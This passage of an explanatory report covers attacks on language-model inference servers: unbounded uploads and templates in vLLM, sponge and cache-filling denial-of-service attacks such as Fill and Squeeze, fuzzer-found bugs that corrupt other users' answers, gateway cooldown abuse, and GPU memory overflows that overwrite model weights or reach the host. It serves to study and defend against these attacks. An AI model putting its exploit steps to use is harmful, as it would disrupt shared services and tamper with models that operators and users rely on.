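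vLLM versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 also checked the 25 MB upload limit only after reading the entire file into memory. A caller could therefore send a file of many gigabytes, and the server might run out of memory before rejecting it. Debian's *CVE-2026-55646* lists 0.24.0 as the fixed version. A related flaw affected requests that gave the web address of a picture or sound file instead of the file itself. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-37237* (2026) reports that vLLM, up to version 0.17.0, downloaded such files with no size limit, so an attacker could make the server fetch a huge file by sending only a short request.

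Request parameters can similarly multiply work. Many servers can return the model's scores for alternative tokens, and the number of scores grows with the number of alternatives requested multiplied by the length of the text. vLLM 0.25.0 limited the memory such requests can use. The project listed the change under engine improvements rather than security fixes, so anyone who read only the security list would have missed it.

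Two other vLLM flaws let callers supply input that the server processed without a suitable limit. One involved chat templates, which are small programs that arrange a conversation into the format a model expects. Templates can contain loops, and a few nested loops can make a single line of text take billions of steps to process. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025121147* reports that callers could exhaust a server's resources by sending their own template. The other flaw involved a function that converts a finished list of tokens back into text. Callers could supply the list directly, and vLLM processed it before applying its length limits, according to Lutra Security. Those limits were designed for lists generated by the model, which would have stopped at the permitted number of tokens.

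### Running out of GPU memory and host memory

An inference server uses two separate pools of memory. GPU memory holds the model and the KV cache. Host memory is the computer's ordinary RAM, where the server receives requests and usually decodes images, audio and video.

A server can often recover from running out of GPU memory. If the GPU's driver can't allocate a block of memory, PyTorch raises an exception. The server can catch this, drop the request and continue with the others. vLLM also reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup and divides it up itself, so it can usually check whether a request will fit before running it. Recovery can still fail if no code handles the exception, or if one of several GPUs working together stops while the others wait for its results.

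Running out of host memory is harder to recover from because Linux normally lets programs allocate more memory than the machine has, on the assumption that they will not use all of it. The request for memory succeeds, and the shortage appears only when the program writes to that memory, which is not a call that can return an error. The kernel then chooses a process, usually the one using the most memory, and kills it with a signal that no program can catch. On a machine dedicated to inference, that process is usually the server.

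A very large request for memory can do less damage than a moderately large one. With its usual settings, Linux refuses to reserve 4 TB on a machine with 256 GB, and Python raises an exception that the server can handle. A request for 51.5 GB succeeds, and may kill the server if other work has already filled most of the memory. Many operators run the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory limit. This protects other programs on the machine, but it also means an attacker has less memory to use up.

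### Why one crash affects every user

A language-model server loads the model once, in a single engine that runs everyone's requests together through continuous batching. If the engine stops, every unfinished answer is lost, along with the KV cache, and users have to send their prompts again. A small web server may start a separate process for each visitor, so that a crash disconnects only one of them. A language-model server cannot easily do this, because each process would need its own copy of the model. With a 140 GB model, ten users would need 1.4 TB of GPU memory.

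Nobody can use the server until it has reloaded the model. A rough estimate of the minimum reload time is the model's size divided by the machine's read speed. The table uses assumed speeds of 5 GB per second for a fast local drive and 1 GB per second for storage over a network.

| Model | Size | Fast local drive | Network storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 3 seconds | 16 seconds |
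| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 28 seconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |

The server also has to start its processes, prepare its GPU kernels and set up the KV cache, which can add a minute or more. But Linux uses spare memory to keep copies of recently read files, so a restart on the same machine can be much faster than the table shows. An attack that exhausts host memory may remove this advantage, because Linux discards those copies when memory runs short.

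If a restart takes five minutes, an attacker can keep the server offline with 12 requests an hour. A per-user rate limit would be unlikely to block so few requests. Ferris argues that the CVSS score of 7.5 understates the danger of CVE-2026-116177 because GPU servers are expensive to restart and often run jobs that cannot resume cleanly.

Running several copies of the server helps against accidental crashes, but it may not help against a request that crashes any copy that processes it. Many services automatically resend a failed request to another machine. If the request caused the failure, the service will send it to each copy in turn.

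## Can valid requests starve a shared language-model server?

Users can slow down a language-model server for everyone else with requests that pass every check, because all users share one engine, one KV cache and one queue. The harm to other users depends largely on whether the cache is full.

### Sponge examples and endless answers

Research on this problem began with sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network do as much work as possible. Inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. A translation system usually treats a common word as one token but may split a string of odd characters into many. A longer token sequence takes more work to read and often produces a longer translation. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), reports that the original work on sponge examples made Microsoft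 Azure's translator respond 6,000 times more slowly with inputs of only 50 characters. A limit on input length would therefore not have helped.

Many later attacks disabled a shortcut that normally saves work. For example, some image classifiers stop early once they are confident, and attackers made pictures that kept them from becoming confident enough to stop. Object detectors usually discard most of their candidate boxes, and attackers made pictures that caused them to keep far more.

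The obvious way to attack a language model is to lengthen its answers. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that make the end token unlikely. They started with a random prompt of 32 tokens and adjusted it up to 300 times, each time using the model's weights to calculate which changes would lower the end token's probability. An attacker therefore needs a copy of the target model or of a similar one.

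The crafted prompts worked well on the open models of the time. They raised the average length of text from Samantha, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, from 314 tokens with normal prompts to 3,952, close to the limit of 4,096. These counts include the prompt. The effect was weaker when words were sampled more randomly. StableLM, another chat model, reached its limit in 98% of trials at a low randomness setting but only 33% at a higher one.

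Dong and colleagues also tested whether such prompts harm other users, by running StableLM on a small server rented from Hugging Face. One attacker among ten users, or five among 100, greatly increased everyone's waiting time. The server took no longer to process a normal request once it had started, so all the extra time was spent in the queue.

### Why a long answer may not delay anyone else

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8.2 billion parameters, on vLLM with a 48 GB GPU and a batch of 16 requests. When 50–75% of the requests used LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition, the time to first token for normal users rose by only about 3–5.7%.

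Wang and colleagues attribute this to continuous batching. Under the older method, static batching, a batch ended only when its longest answer was complete, so one endless answer held up everyone else. With continuous batching, an endless answer occupies one of the 16 places while the other 15 keep changing hands. They derived a limit on the average extra delay that one hostile request causes:

extra delay ≤ time to read the hostile prompt ÷ number of places in the batch

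If the server takes 100 milliseconds to read the prompt, the limit with 16 places is 6.25 milliseconds. This limit does not depend on the length of the answer, so an attacker gains nothing by making the model write ten times as much.

The formula assumes that the server has free places and memory. Sixteen endless answers would fill all 16 places, however the server scheduled them. This may be why Dong and colleagues saw long queues on their small rented server. Continuous batching protects other users from long answers only until the cache is full. In Wang and colleagues' own main experiment, LoopLLM raised the average time to first token on the same model from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the server ran out of cache space more than a thousand times.

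Even before that point, hostile requests slow everyone down a little. The GPU reads the stored keys and values of every active request to produce each new token, and this takes longer as the cache fills. In the test with 50–75% hostile requests, each token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer.

### How many tokens fit on one GPU

The memory that the KV cache needs for each token is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

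The 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer has several KV heads, which store separate keys and values. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen3-8B, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 layers and 8 KV heads according to its model card, and a head size of 128 according to its configuration file. At the usual two bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of cache, or about 147 kilobytes. The text of a token is typically only a few bytes long, so its cache entry is tens of thousands of times larger. If the model had a KV head for each of its 32 query heads, as many older models did, each token would need about 590 kilobytes.

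The model's files take up 16.4 GB, according to Qwen's download page. Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the GPU's 48 GB, which is 43.2 GB. Subtracting the model leaves 26.8 GB, enough for about 182,000 tokens. The actual capacity is somewhat lower because the server also needs memory for its calculations.

| Request | Tokens, including the answer | Cache memory | How many fit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
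| Short question | 500 | 74 MB | 363 |
| Long document with a summary | 8,000 | 1.2 GB | 22 |
| Conversation at the model's native limit | 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 5 |

Five users with very long conversations could nearly fill a server that has room for hundreds of short questions, even if none of them is an attacker. According to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a few heavy customers or an unexpectedly popular feature can saturate shared hardware and slow the service for others.

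### What happens when the cache is full

As the cache fills, requests first get stuck in the queue. Suppose the cache has room for 2,000 more tokens. The next request has a prompt of 3,000 tokens, and behind it are ten questions of 100 tokens each. All ten questions would fit, but vLLM admits requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. The questions have to wait until a running request finishes and frees enough memory for the long prompt. This is called head-of-line blocking. Without the arrival-order rule, a steady stream of small requests might keep the large one waiting forever.

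Meanwhile, the answers in progress keep growing. When one needs more memory and none is left, vLLM evicts the request that joined the batch most recently and moves it to the front of the queue. Current versions delete the evicted request's keys and values, so when the request resumes, the server has to process the prompt again, along with the part of the answer already written. Older versions copied the keys and values to host memory and back, which avoids the repeated calculation but also takes time.

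Eviction can force the server to process far more tokens than the attacker pays for. If an attacker's answer grows by 16 tokens and forces out an 8,000-token request, the attacker pays for 16 tokens and the server has to process 8,000 again, 500 times as many. According to Wang and colleagues, the server's recovery time divided by the attacker's cost grows at least in proportion to L/δ, where L is the length of the evicted request and δ is the number of tokens the attacker added. Because this ratio divides time by money, it shows how the imbalance grows but does not measure the damage.

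The 500-to-one ratio exaggerates the lost time, because a GPU can reprocess thousands of existing tokens together, much faster than it generated them one at a time. Wang and colleagues also state that recomputation grows with the square of the length for long texts. That would matter little for Qwen3-8B. By a rough count of its arithmetic, the quadratic part exceeds the rest only above about 47,000 tokens, which is beyond the model's native limit of 32,768. Within that limit, recomputing a request twice as long takes a little more than twice the work.

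### Measured slowdowns

Wang and colleagues' own attack, Fill and Squeeze, uses both effects. It fills the cache with requests for long answers, then adds smaller requests to keep the server near its limit, so the server repeatedly evicts and restarts requests. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer's access. One version used plain-text prompts, such as a request for a story with a long commentary after every sentence. Another used prompts from ExtendAttack, an earlier attack that makes models reason at length about trivial puzzles.

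The table gives the average time to first token for normal users, in seconds.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio (Dong and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

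The paper's abstract gives a slowdown of 75–742 times compared with no attack, while its introduction gives 20–280 times compared with earlier attacks. The abstract's range matches the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B and Gemma, but leaves out the DeepSeek model, where the slowdown was 68 times. The introduction's range comes closest to the ExtendAttack version on Qwen3-8B, where the delay was 20 times as long as with LoopLLM and about 300 times as long as with Engorgio. Over the whole table, the delay ranges from 0.4 to about 800 times that of earlier attacks. The 0.4 is for the DeepSeek model, on which ExtendAttack alone caused a longer delay than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze.

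The plain-text attack on Qwen3-8B delayed some requests far more than others. The average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. Answers that had already started also slowed, from an average of 35 milliseconds per token to 194. Each run cost the attacker $0.42 to $0.95 at typical prices, compared with $0.68 to $1.18 for the earlier attacks.

More evictions did not mean longer waits. On Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM caused 1,104 evictions and the plain-text attack only 618, but the wait was six times as long with the plain-text attack. In a separate test, filling the cache without the second stage caused 854 evictions and an average wait of 3.6 seconds, while the full attack caused 268 evictions and a wait of 12.1 seconds. The blocked queue therefore seems to cause most of the delay before an answer begins.

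When Wang and colleagues imitated real traffic patterns, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times because normal users had already filled part of the cache.

### Would this work on a larger server?

The main tests used one GPU, models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings. Those settings include a cache shared by all customers, no limit on each customer's share, and a strict first-come, first-served queue. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on a production service and do not claim that it works on every server.

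At the same strength, the attack no longer had much effect when the model was spread over eight GPUs. Together, the GPUs held only one copy of Qwen3-8B, which left about 329 GB for the cache, enough for 2.2 million tokens, or 12 times as much as on one GPU. This result is only partly reassuring, because operators usually buy eight GPUs to run a much larger model, which takes up far more of the memory. An attacker could also send more requests, although this would cost more.

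The attack did not slow Llama-3.1-8B, even on one GPU. Its time to first token was 127 milliseconds during the attack and 144 without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to stop early and to a limit of 8,192 tokens per request. Llama 3.1 can handle about 128,000 tokens, so the limit was probably a setting in their server that other operators could copy.

The inference server SGLang was in some ways easier to attack than vLLM. Before SGLang admits a request, it sets aside space for the answer, up to 4,096 tokens. The server is then less likely to run out of memory later, but it can count as full while much of its memory is empty. If it has room for 182,000 tokens, 44 requests that each allow a 4,096-token answer would make it count as full, even if every answer were a single sentence. As a result, cruder attacks also worked. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused an average wait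 of 267 seconds, longer than the 212 seconds from Fill and Squeeze. Even Engorgio, which had no effect on vLLM with the same model, caused a wait of 201 seconds.

### Testing a server with timed requests

Fill and Squeeze exploits scheduling rules that work as designed. Valid requests can also trigger bugs that appear only when several requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer), a fuzzer built to look for these bugs.

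GRIEF changes a timetable of requests, which Zhao and colleagues call a trace, whereas the fuzzer that Stevens and colleagues used in 2017 changed the bytes of a single file. A simple trace might send request A, then 40 milliseconds later send request B, which begins with the same text, and 15 milliseconds after that cancel A. GRIEF can move B earlier, remove the cancellation, or join part of this trace to part of another. It monitors response times, memory use and, where the server reports them, KV-cache events, and keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour or heavy load.

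GRIEF can also give two requests exactly the same prompt while changing the traffic around them. If the answers then differ, the prompt cannot be the cause. But language models sometimes give different answers for harmless reasons, and response times vary too, so GRIEF checks each suspicious result:

1. After running a trace, it looks for timeouts, stalls, long delays, damaged answers and cache memory that the server failed to release.
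2. It replays a suspicious trace under controlled conditions, with random word choice turned off.
3. If an answer has changed, it finds the first token that differs and compares the probabilities of the old and new tokens in the replay. It dismisses the case if they are nearly tied.
4. For some features, it also examines the record of cache events. It reports a fault in the cache only if the fault recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

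For example, if the replay gives "big" a probability of 41% and "large" 40%, a tiny rounding difference could easily change the model's choice. If the original answer was "63", but the replay gives "87" a probability of 95% and "63" almost zero, something probably went wrong in the server. This test is cautious, so GRIEF may miss bugs that change the model's choice only when two options are about equally likely.

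Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed ten, and two had CVE numbers. The paper's table of results adds up to only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or leaks between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes and hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

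The paper does not explain the difference. All ten confirmed findings are in the table, so the missing two must be unconfirmed.

### One client against eight

The most severe slowdown was in vLLM. Zhao and colleagues set up eight clients that sent normal requests and one attacker that repeatedly sent the same type of valid request, one at a time. The researchers withheld the parameters that made this request harmful.

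| Phase | Normal requests | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3,618 completed | 12.1 milliseconds |
| During the attack (47 minutes) | 16 received a first token | 18.8 seconds |
| After the attack | 3,552 completed | 12.2 milliseconds |

The phases may have differed in length, so their request counts are only roughly comparable. The median delay for the 16 requests that made any progress was about 1,550 times the normal figure, though the paper gives 1,361 times elsewhere. After those 16, no normal request received a first token until the attack stopped. The server kept running throughout and reported no errors.

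Zhao and colleagues traced the activity of vLLM's engine and found a cause other than a full cache. The attacker's request made the CPU do more work for each new token, and the operating system kept pausing the engine. The GPU sat idle between the engine's instructions. A better queueing rule would not have helped, because the engine cannot apply its queueing rules while it is paused.

This experiment used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on an H100, a powerful GPU. Zhao and colleagues argue that this setup makes the result more worrying, since the server was far from overloaded. That is a good reason not to blame a shortage of GPU power. But a small model also finishes each step quickly, so extra work on the main processor takes up a larger share of the total time than it would with a large model. The same request might slow a server much less if its model were a hundred times the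 size.

### A crash from requests that were each valid

GRIEF crashed SGLang after about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts. The bug involves LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model, for example to suit one company. SGLang can run requests for different adapters in the same batch.

The 53-event trace that caused the crash combined a nearly full cache, prompts of different lengths, and closely spaced requests for the base model and two adapters. SGLang handled each condition when it occurred alone, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters the server had loaded. The scheduler then assembled a batch that the server could not run, and an internal check ended the process.

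When Zhao and colleagues replayed the trace on a freshly started server, it crashed in about ten seconds. The log showed mostly normal activity and successful answers between the requests that caused the crash and the crash itself, so an operator who had only the log would struggle to tell which requests were responsible. GRIEF keeps the full timetable, which developers can replay.

### Wrong answers for other users

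Corrupted state was the largest group of findings. In one vLLM bug, CVE-2026-7141, a request could reuse outdated KV cache data from another request. The resulting answer was still fluent but could be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested this bug with Qwen3-8B and school maths problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. Normal requests did not change the answers. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but 63 in all ten under attack, because it left the friend's 24 outfits out of the sum.

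In other cases the model repeated its reasoning, or gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. The researchers scored one answer as wrong even though the model had calculated the correct result, 20. The model kept rechecking its work until it reached the length limit, and the scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. The bug had disturbed the model's reasoning, but the model never concluded that the answer was 40.

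An attacker could spoil another user's answer but not choose its content. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. This also makes it unlikely that the wrong answers contained text from the attacker's prompt, although the paper describes one symptom as a value copied from another request. The evaluation gives examples but not the share of answers that the bug corrupted, so it is hard to judge how often users would have been affected.

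This bug is hard to detect, like the wrong-answer bugs that Stevens and colleagues looked for in 2017. Monitoring for errors and slow responses would not reveal it, and most users would not notice it. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10, all several versions old by late 2026.

### Quotas and fairer queues

Fixing individual bugs will not stop Fill and Squeeze. Wang and colleagues discuss several changes to the server that would weaken it:

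| Change | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each customer's share of the cache | One customer cannot fill it | Memory may sit unused while a long request waits |
| Let small requests pass a large one that does not fit | The queue keeps moving | The large request may wait a very long time |
| Take turns between customers | A customer who sends many requests cannot dominate the queue | People with long documents may wait longer |
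| Evict the request that uses the most memory | The attacker's own requests are likelier to go | Honest users with long documents lose more work |
| Limit the length of answers | Requests take up less of the cache | Some legitimate answers end too soon |

Limiting each customer's share of the cache is the most direct remedy, but a strict limit is hard to apply on a small server. If ten customers divided the 182,000 tokens on Wang and colleagues' GPU equally, each would get about 18,000, too little for one conversation at Qwen3-8B's native context limit. A more flexible server could lend unused memory to customers and reclaim it when others need it, but it would have to evict someone's request to do so.

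An attacker can get around a limit on each account by opening several accounts, so Wang and colleagues recommend applying the limit to the person or organisation behind the accounts. This is easier for a company with paying customers than for a free public chatbot.

The queueing changes would help people who are waiting to start more than people whose answers have already begun, because the attacker's running requests still occupy memory and the GPU still has to read their keys and values. An attacker could also adapt, for example by sending small requests to fill the places a more flexible queue opens up. Apart from the tests with more GPUs and the accidental evidence from Llama, Wang and colleagues did not measure how well these defences work.

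Filtering prompts is less promising. Dong and colleagues' prompts are mostly gibberish, so a filter could look for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. But when they tried this, the filter also blocked too many legitimate prompts. Fill and Squeeze can use ordinary English, which such a filter would let through. Wang and colleagues instead suggest monitoring customers over time and slowing down those who repeatedly send short prompts that produce maximum-length answers. Some honest customers do this too, such as those who use a model to write long reports.

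Even when each customer has a separate quota, one customer can disrupt others through other records they share. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, studied LiteLLM, a gateway that distributes requests from many customers among several model servers. If a server returns certain errors, LiteLLM stops using it for a short time, five seconds by default. It kept one record of these pauses for all customers. In one test, an attacker who had used up their own quota sent two more requests. The gateway rejected both without contacting any server, but it recorded two healthy servers as failing and sent another customer's requests to a backup. If that customer requires its data to stay in one region, using a backup elsewhere may violate that requirement.

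A pause can also last longer than the problem that caused it. Gao and colleagues set the pause to 15 seconds and sent a burst of requests that exceeded the servers' limits. Three, six and nine seconds after the burst ended, the servers answered direct requests normally, but the gateway still refused the other customer. In a 90-second test with simulated servers and no quotas for individual customers, an attacker active about 1.5% of the time blocked 148 of 219 requests.

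Gao and colleagues changed the gateway so that an error caused by too many requests paused the server only for the customer who had triggered it. Other faults, such as a real server failure, still paused it for everyone. Across five pairs of runs, the original gateway sent 54 of the other customer's 60 requests to the backup after the servers had recovered, while the changed gateway sent none. The change also made the gateway send more requests that were bound to fail, because customers who share an exhausted quota now each have to hit the limit separately.

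## What can an overflow in GPU memory do to a model?

An overflow in GPU memory can change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Every request uses the same copy of the weights, so if one malicious request overwrites them, every later request gets its answer from the damaged model until someone reloads the weights. The vLLM cache bug that GRIEF found also changed other users' answers, but only for requests that ran alongside the attacker's.

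In the demonstrations from 2024 onwards, the researchers wrote the vulnerable code themselves. Their results show how much damage a suitable overflow could do if a framework contained one.

### Three kinds of GPU memory

A program on an Nvidia GPU uses several memory spaces. Three matter here:

| Memory | Location | Who is meant to use it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | the GPU's main memory chips | every thread in the program | weights, KV cache, inputs, intermediate results |
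| Local | the same chips | one thread | that thread's stack, sometimes including a return address |
| Shared | on the processor itself | one thread block, a group of threads that work together | data the group needs often |

Global memory holds both the model's weights and the images that untrusted users upload. The server copies each new image there and may resize or filter it before passing it to the model. The image's buffer can easily end up next to the weights, because frameworks such as PyTorch reserve large blocks of GPU memory and divide them up as needed. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) notes that many CUDA programs split a single allocation among several data structures.

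Suppose a buffer in GPU memory has room for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, stored as four-byte numbers, and is directly followed by the weights of the first layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The layer's 9,408 weights take up 37,632 bytes, and each row of the picture takes up 2,688 bytes. If a faulty function copied the picture into the buffer without checking its height, a picture 14 rows too tall would overwrite all of the layer's weights.

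The GPU would not stop this, because every address involved belongs to the same program. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests that accessed memory outside an ordinary global buffer. All ten succeeded on each of three GPUs, including the A100 and GH200 used in data centres. Nvidia's memory checker caught only two of them. It misses an overflow that runs straight from one buffer into the next, because it checks for accesses to memory that belongs to no buffer.

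### The mind control attack

In 2021, Sang-Ok Park and four co-authors published the first practical attack on deep-learning frameworks through GPU memory. Their "mind control" attack made predictions in TensorFlow, Caffe and Microsoft's CNTK no better than random guesses.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams et al., 2025) describes an attack that exploits a memory error to run code on the GPU. That code overwrites some of the model's GPU kernels with instructions that do nothing, so the model skips part of its calculation. In the paper's test on CifarNet, a small image classifier, the attack stopped the second of the model's eight GPU kernels from running.

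Park's team used two consumer graphics cards, the GTX 950 and GTX 1050, from Nvidia's Maxwell and Pascal generations. The attack worked because programs could write to the memory pages that held GPU code. But the team agreed with earlier researchers that return addresses were hidden from the program, which would rule out overwriting them, one of the usual ways to hijack control flow.

### Overflows that cross from one memory to another

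Nvidia changed its GPUs considerably with the Volta generation in 2017. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) examined Volta and later GPUs by copying out their memory and reconstructing the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations.

Researchers found that each piece of a GPU's local memory has two addresses. The first is the same for every thread, and the GPU uses the thread's identity to find that thread's own data. The second is an ordinary address that leads to the same place whichever thread uses it, so any thread that knows it can read or change another thread's stack.

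The machine instruction used to access memory also affects whether an overflow can cross from one memory space to another. Each space has its own read and write instructions, and generic instructions work on all three.

| Overflowing buffer | Instruction | Can it reach global memory? | Whose local memory can it reach? | Can it reach shared memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | global only | yes | any thread in the same GPU kernel | no |
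| Global | generic | yes | any thread in the same GPU kernel | yes, within its block |
| Local | local only | no | its own thread | no |
| Local | generic | yes | any thread in the same GPU kernel | yes, within its block |
| Shared | shared only | no | none | yes, within its block |
| Shared | generic | yes | any thread in the same GPU kernel | yes, within its block |

An overflow in global memory is the most dangerous because it can reach every active thread's stack with either type of instruction. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Nvidia's compiler always used the local-only instructions for local buffers, and these confine the overflow to one thread's stack.

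The distance between local and global memory also limits what an overflow can do. On the test machine, their addresses were at least 268 million bytes apart. A function that simply copies too much data would probably hit an invalid address and crash before crossing that gap. To cross it, an attacker would need to control the position of the write as well as its length.

### Running instructions hidden in a picture

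An overflow confined to one thread's stack can still hijack that thread. Guo and colleagues found that on newer GPUs the return address is sometimes on the stack, near the function's local variables. The compiler usually keeps the address in a register, a small store inside the processor that an overflow can't reach. The compiler moves it to the stack when a function calls itself or has too many variables for the registers.

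CPUs normally prevent programs from executing data or overwriting their own code. The GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested had neither protection, so an attacker could send instructions disguised as data and run them, or change the instructions of an existing GPU kernel. Nvidia could prevent changes to kernels fairly easily, because the page tables already have a read-only setting. The driver leaves it off, but it blocked writes when the researchers turned it on. They found no equivalent setting to stop the GPU from executing data.

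To test an attack on a model, they added a faulty matrix multiplication function to the software that prepares pictures. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an oversized picture whose pixel values are also GPU instructions.
2. Each thread copies its share of the picture into a local array that is too small. The copy fills the array with the instructions and replaces the return address with the array's own address.
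3. When the function finishes, the thread jumps to the array and runs the instructions, which write large numbers over the model's weights.

The attacker was a remote user who could send requests and knew where the weights were in GPU memory. Their addresses were easier to find than on many servers because the application ran in a virtual machine with Nvidia's vGPU software, which shares one GPU among several virtual machines. With vGPU, address randomisation (ASLR) has no effect on the GPU, even when it is switched on.

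Guo and colleagues also tried return-oriented programming (ROP), which reuses code that is already in memory. The attacker fills the stack with the addresses of short code fragments, each ending in a return instruction, so that each fragment leads to the next. The researchers found 52 usable fragments in the Nvidia library code that every CUDA program loads onto the GPU, and seven of them could alter memory. The fragment they chose let them control where they wrote but not what.

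### How much accuracy the models lost

The researchers changed only the first layer of each model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before | 10% of first-layer weights set to a large value | All set to a large value | All overwritten using ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.83 |
| VGG-19 | 83.56 | 13.46 | 9.66 | 10.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97 | 58.21 | 44.35 | 65.33 |
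| Vision Transformer | 93.64 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 88.54 |

Random guessing would score 10% for ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which had ten categories, and 0.1% for the other two models, which had a thousand. The Vision Transformer's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, while ResNet-50 kept a surprising amount of its accuracy, which the paper does not explain. Even so, changing 10% of the first layer's weights, only about 940 of the 25.6 million in a standard ResNet-50, lowered its accuracy by nearly 27 percentage points.

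Guo and colleagues write that the ROP attack left accuracy largely unaffected because the fragment happened to write small values close to the original weights. Accuracy did hold up in most of the models when the attack changed 10% or 20% of the weights. But VGG-19's accuracy fell to 62.77% at the 20% level, and that of both ten-category models fell to chance when the attack overwrote the whole layer.

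They also attacked three small Flan-T5 language models and measured the effects with a test of general knowledge. Writing large values again reduced the models to guessing. ROP lowered the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0%.

An operator who regularly tested the model on questions with known answers would quickly notice if its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. An attacker who can choose both the address and the new value could make smaller, less noticeable changes, perhaps altering the model's output only for certain inputs. Guo and colleagues did not test such an attack. Hardware faults that flip bits in memory can also damage weights, even if the software has no bugs.

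### Arbitrary computation with Nvidia's own code

The 52 fragments were too limited for an attacker to build arbitrary programs. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, found 278 in the GPU code of a newer version of Nvidia's library. They also used fragments that do not load the next address from the stack. Such a fragment would normally end the chain, so they first ran another fragment that loaded both its own address and the next one.

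With the library's fragments alone, they reproduced every type of operation needed for arbitrary computation. So even if Nvidia stopped GPUs from executing data, attackers could still assemble programs from existing code. Common deep-learning libraries had even more fragments, and Roels and colleagues counted 8,317 of the additional ones in PyTorch's GPU code. But the fragments change between CUDA versions, so an attacker needs to know which version the victim uses.

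Roels and colleagues also tested two protections. One is an Nvidia compiler feature that places a secret check value in front of the return address. The compiler leaves this value out of functions it classifies as low-risk, and the researchers hijacked one of those. When a check fails, the GPU kernel stops, but the main program continues and the next GPU kernel uses the same secret, so an attacker can keep guessing. An attacker who can overwrite the secret's seven random bytes one at a time needs at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses, whereas guessing all seven at once could take about 72 quadrillion.

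The other protection was ASLR. Guo and colleagues had reported that Nvidia's library stayed at a fixed address even with ASLR on. Roels and colleagues found that the address did change, but only when the program restarted. Nvidia may have changed this between versions, since Guo's team tested CUDA up to 12.4 and Roels's team used 12.6. Even when the address changes, the protection is weak, because all the code moves by the same amount and one leaked address reveals the rest.

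### From the GPU to the host

These attacks stay on the GPU. They can ruin a model's answers, but they do not give the attacker control of the host computer. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents GHOST-ATTACK, which does give the attacker that control.

It exploits a Linux feature called Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), which lets GPU code use the host program's memory directly, so programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. HMM gives the GPU access to nearly everything in that memory, including return addresses and function pointers. It has been on by default since version 535 of Nvidia's open-source driver, if the CUDA and Linux versions are recent enough, so a program is exposed even if its developers never intended to use HMM.

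The researchers added a faulty GPU kernel to PyTorch that copied part of a request into a fixed buffer without checking its length. The buffer was near a function pointer. An attack had three stages:

1. An overlong request replaces the function pointer, and the GPU runs instructions contained in the request.
2. Those instructions find out where the host program's code and data are. ASLR should hide this, but Nvidia's CUDA library puts one region at the same address every time, and that region leads to a record of the program's memory layout.
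3. The instructions overwrite a function pointer in the host program. When the program next calls that function, it runs code of the attacker's choice.

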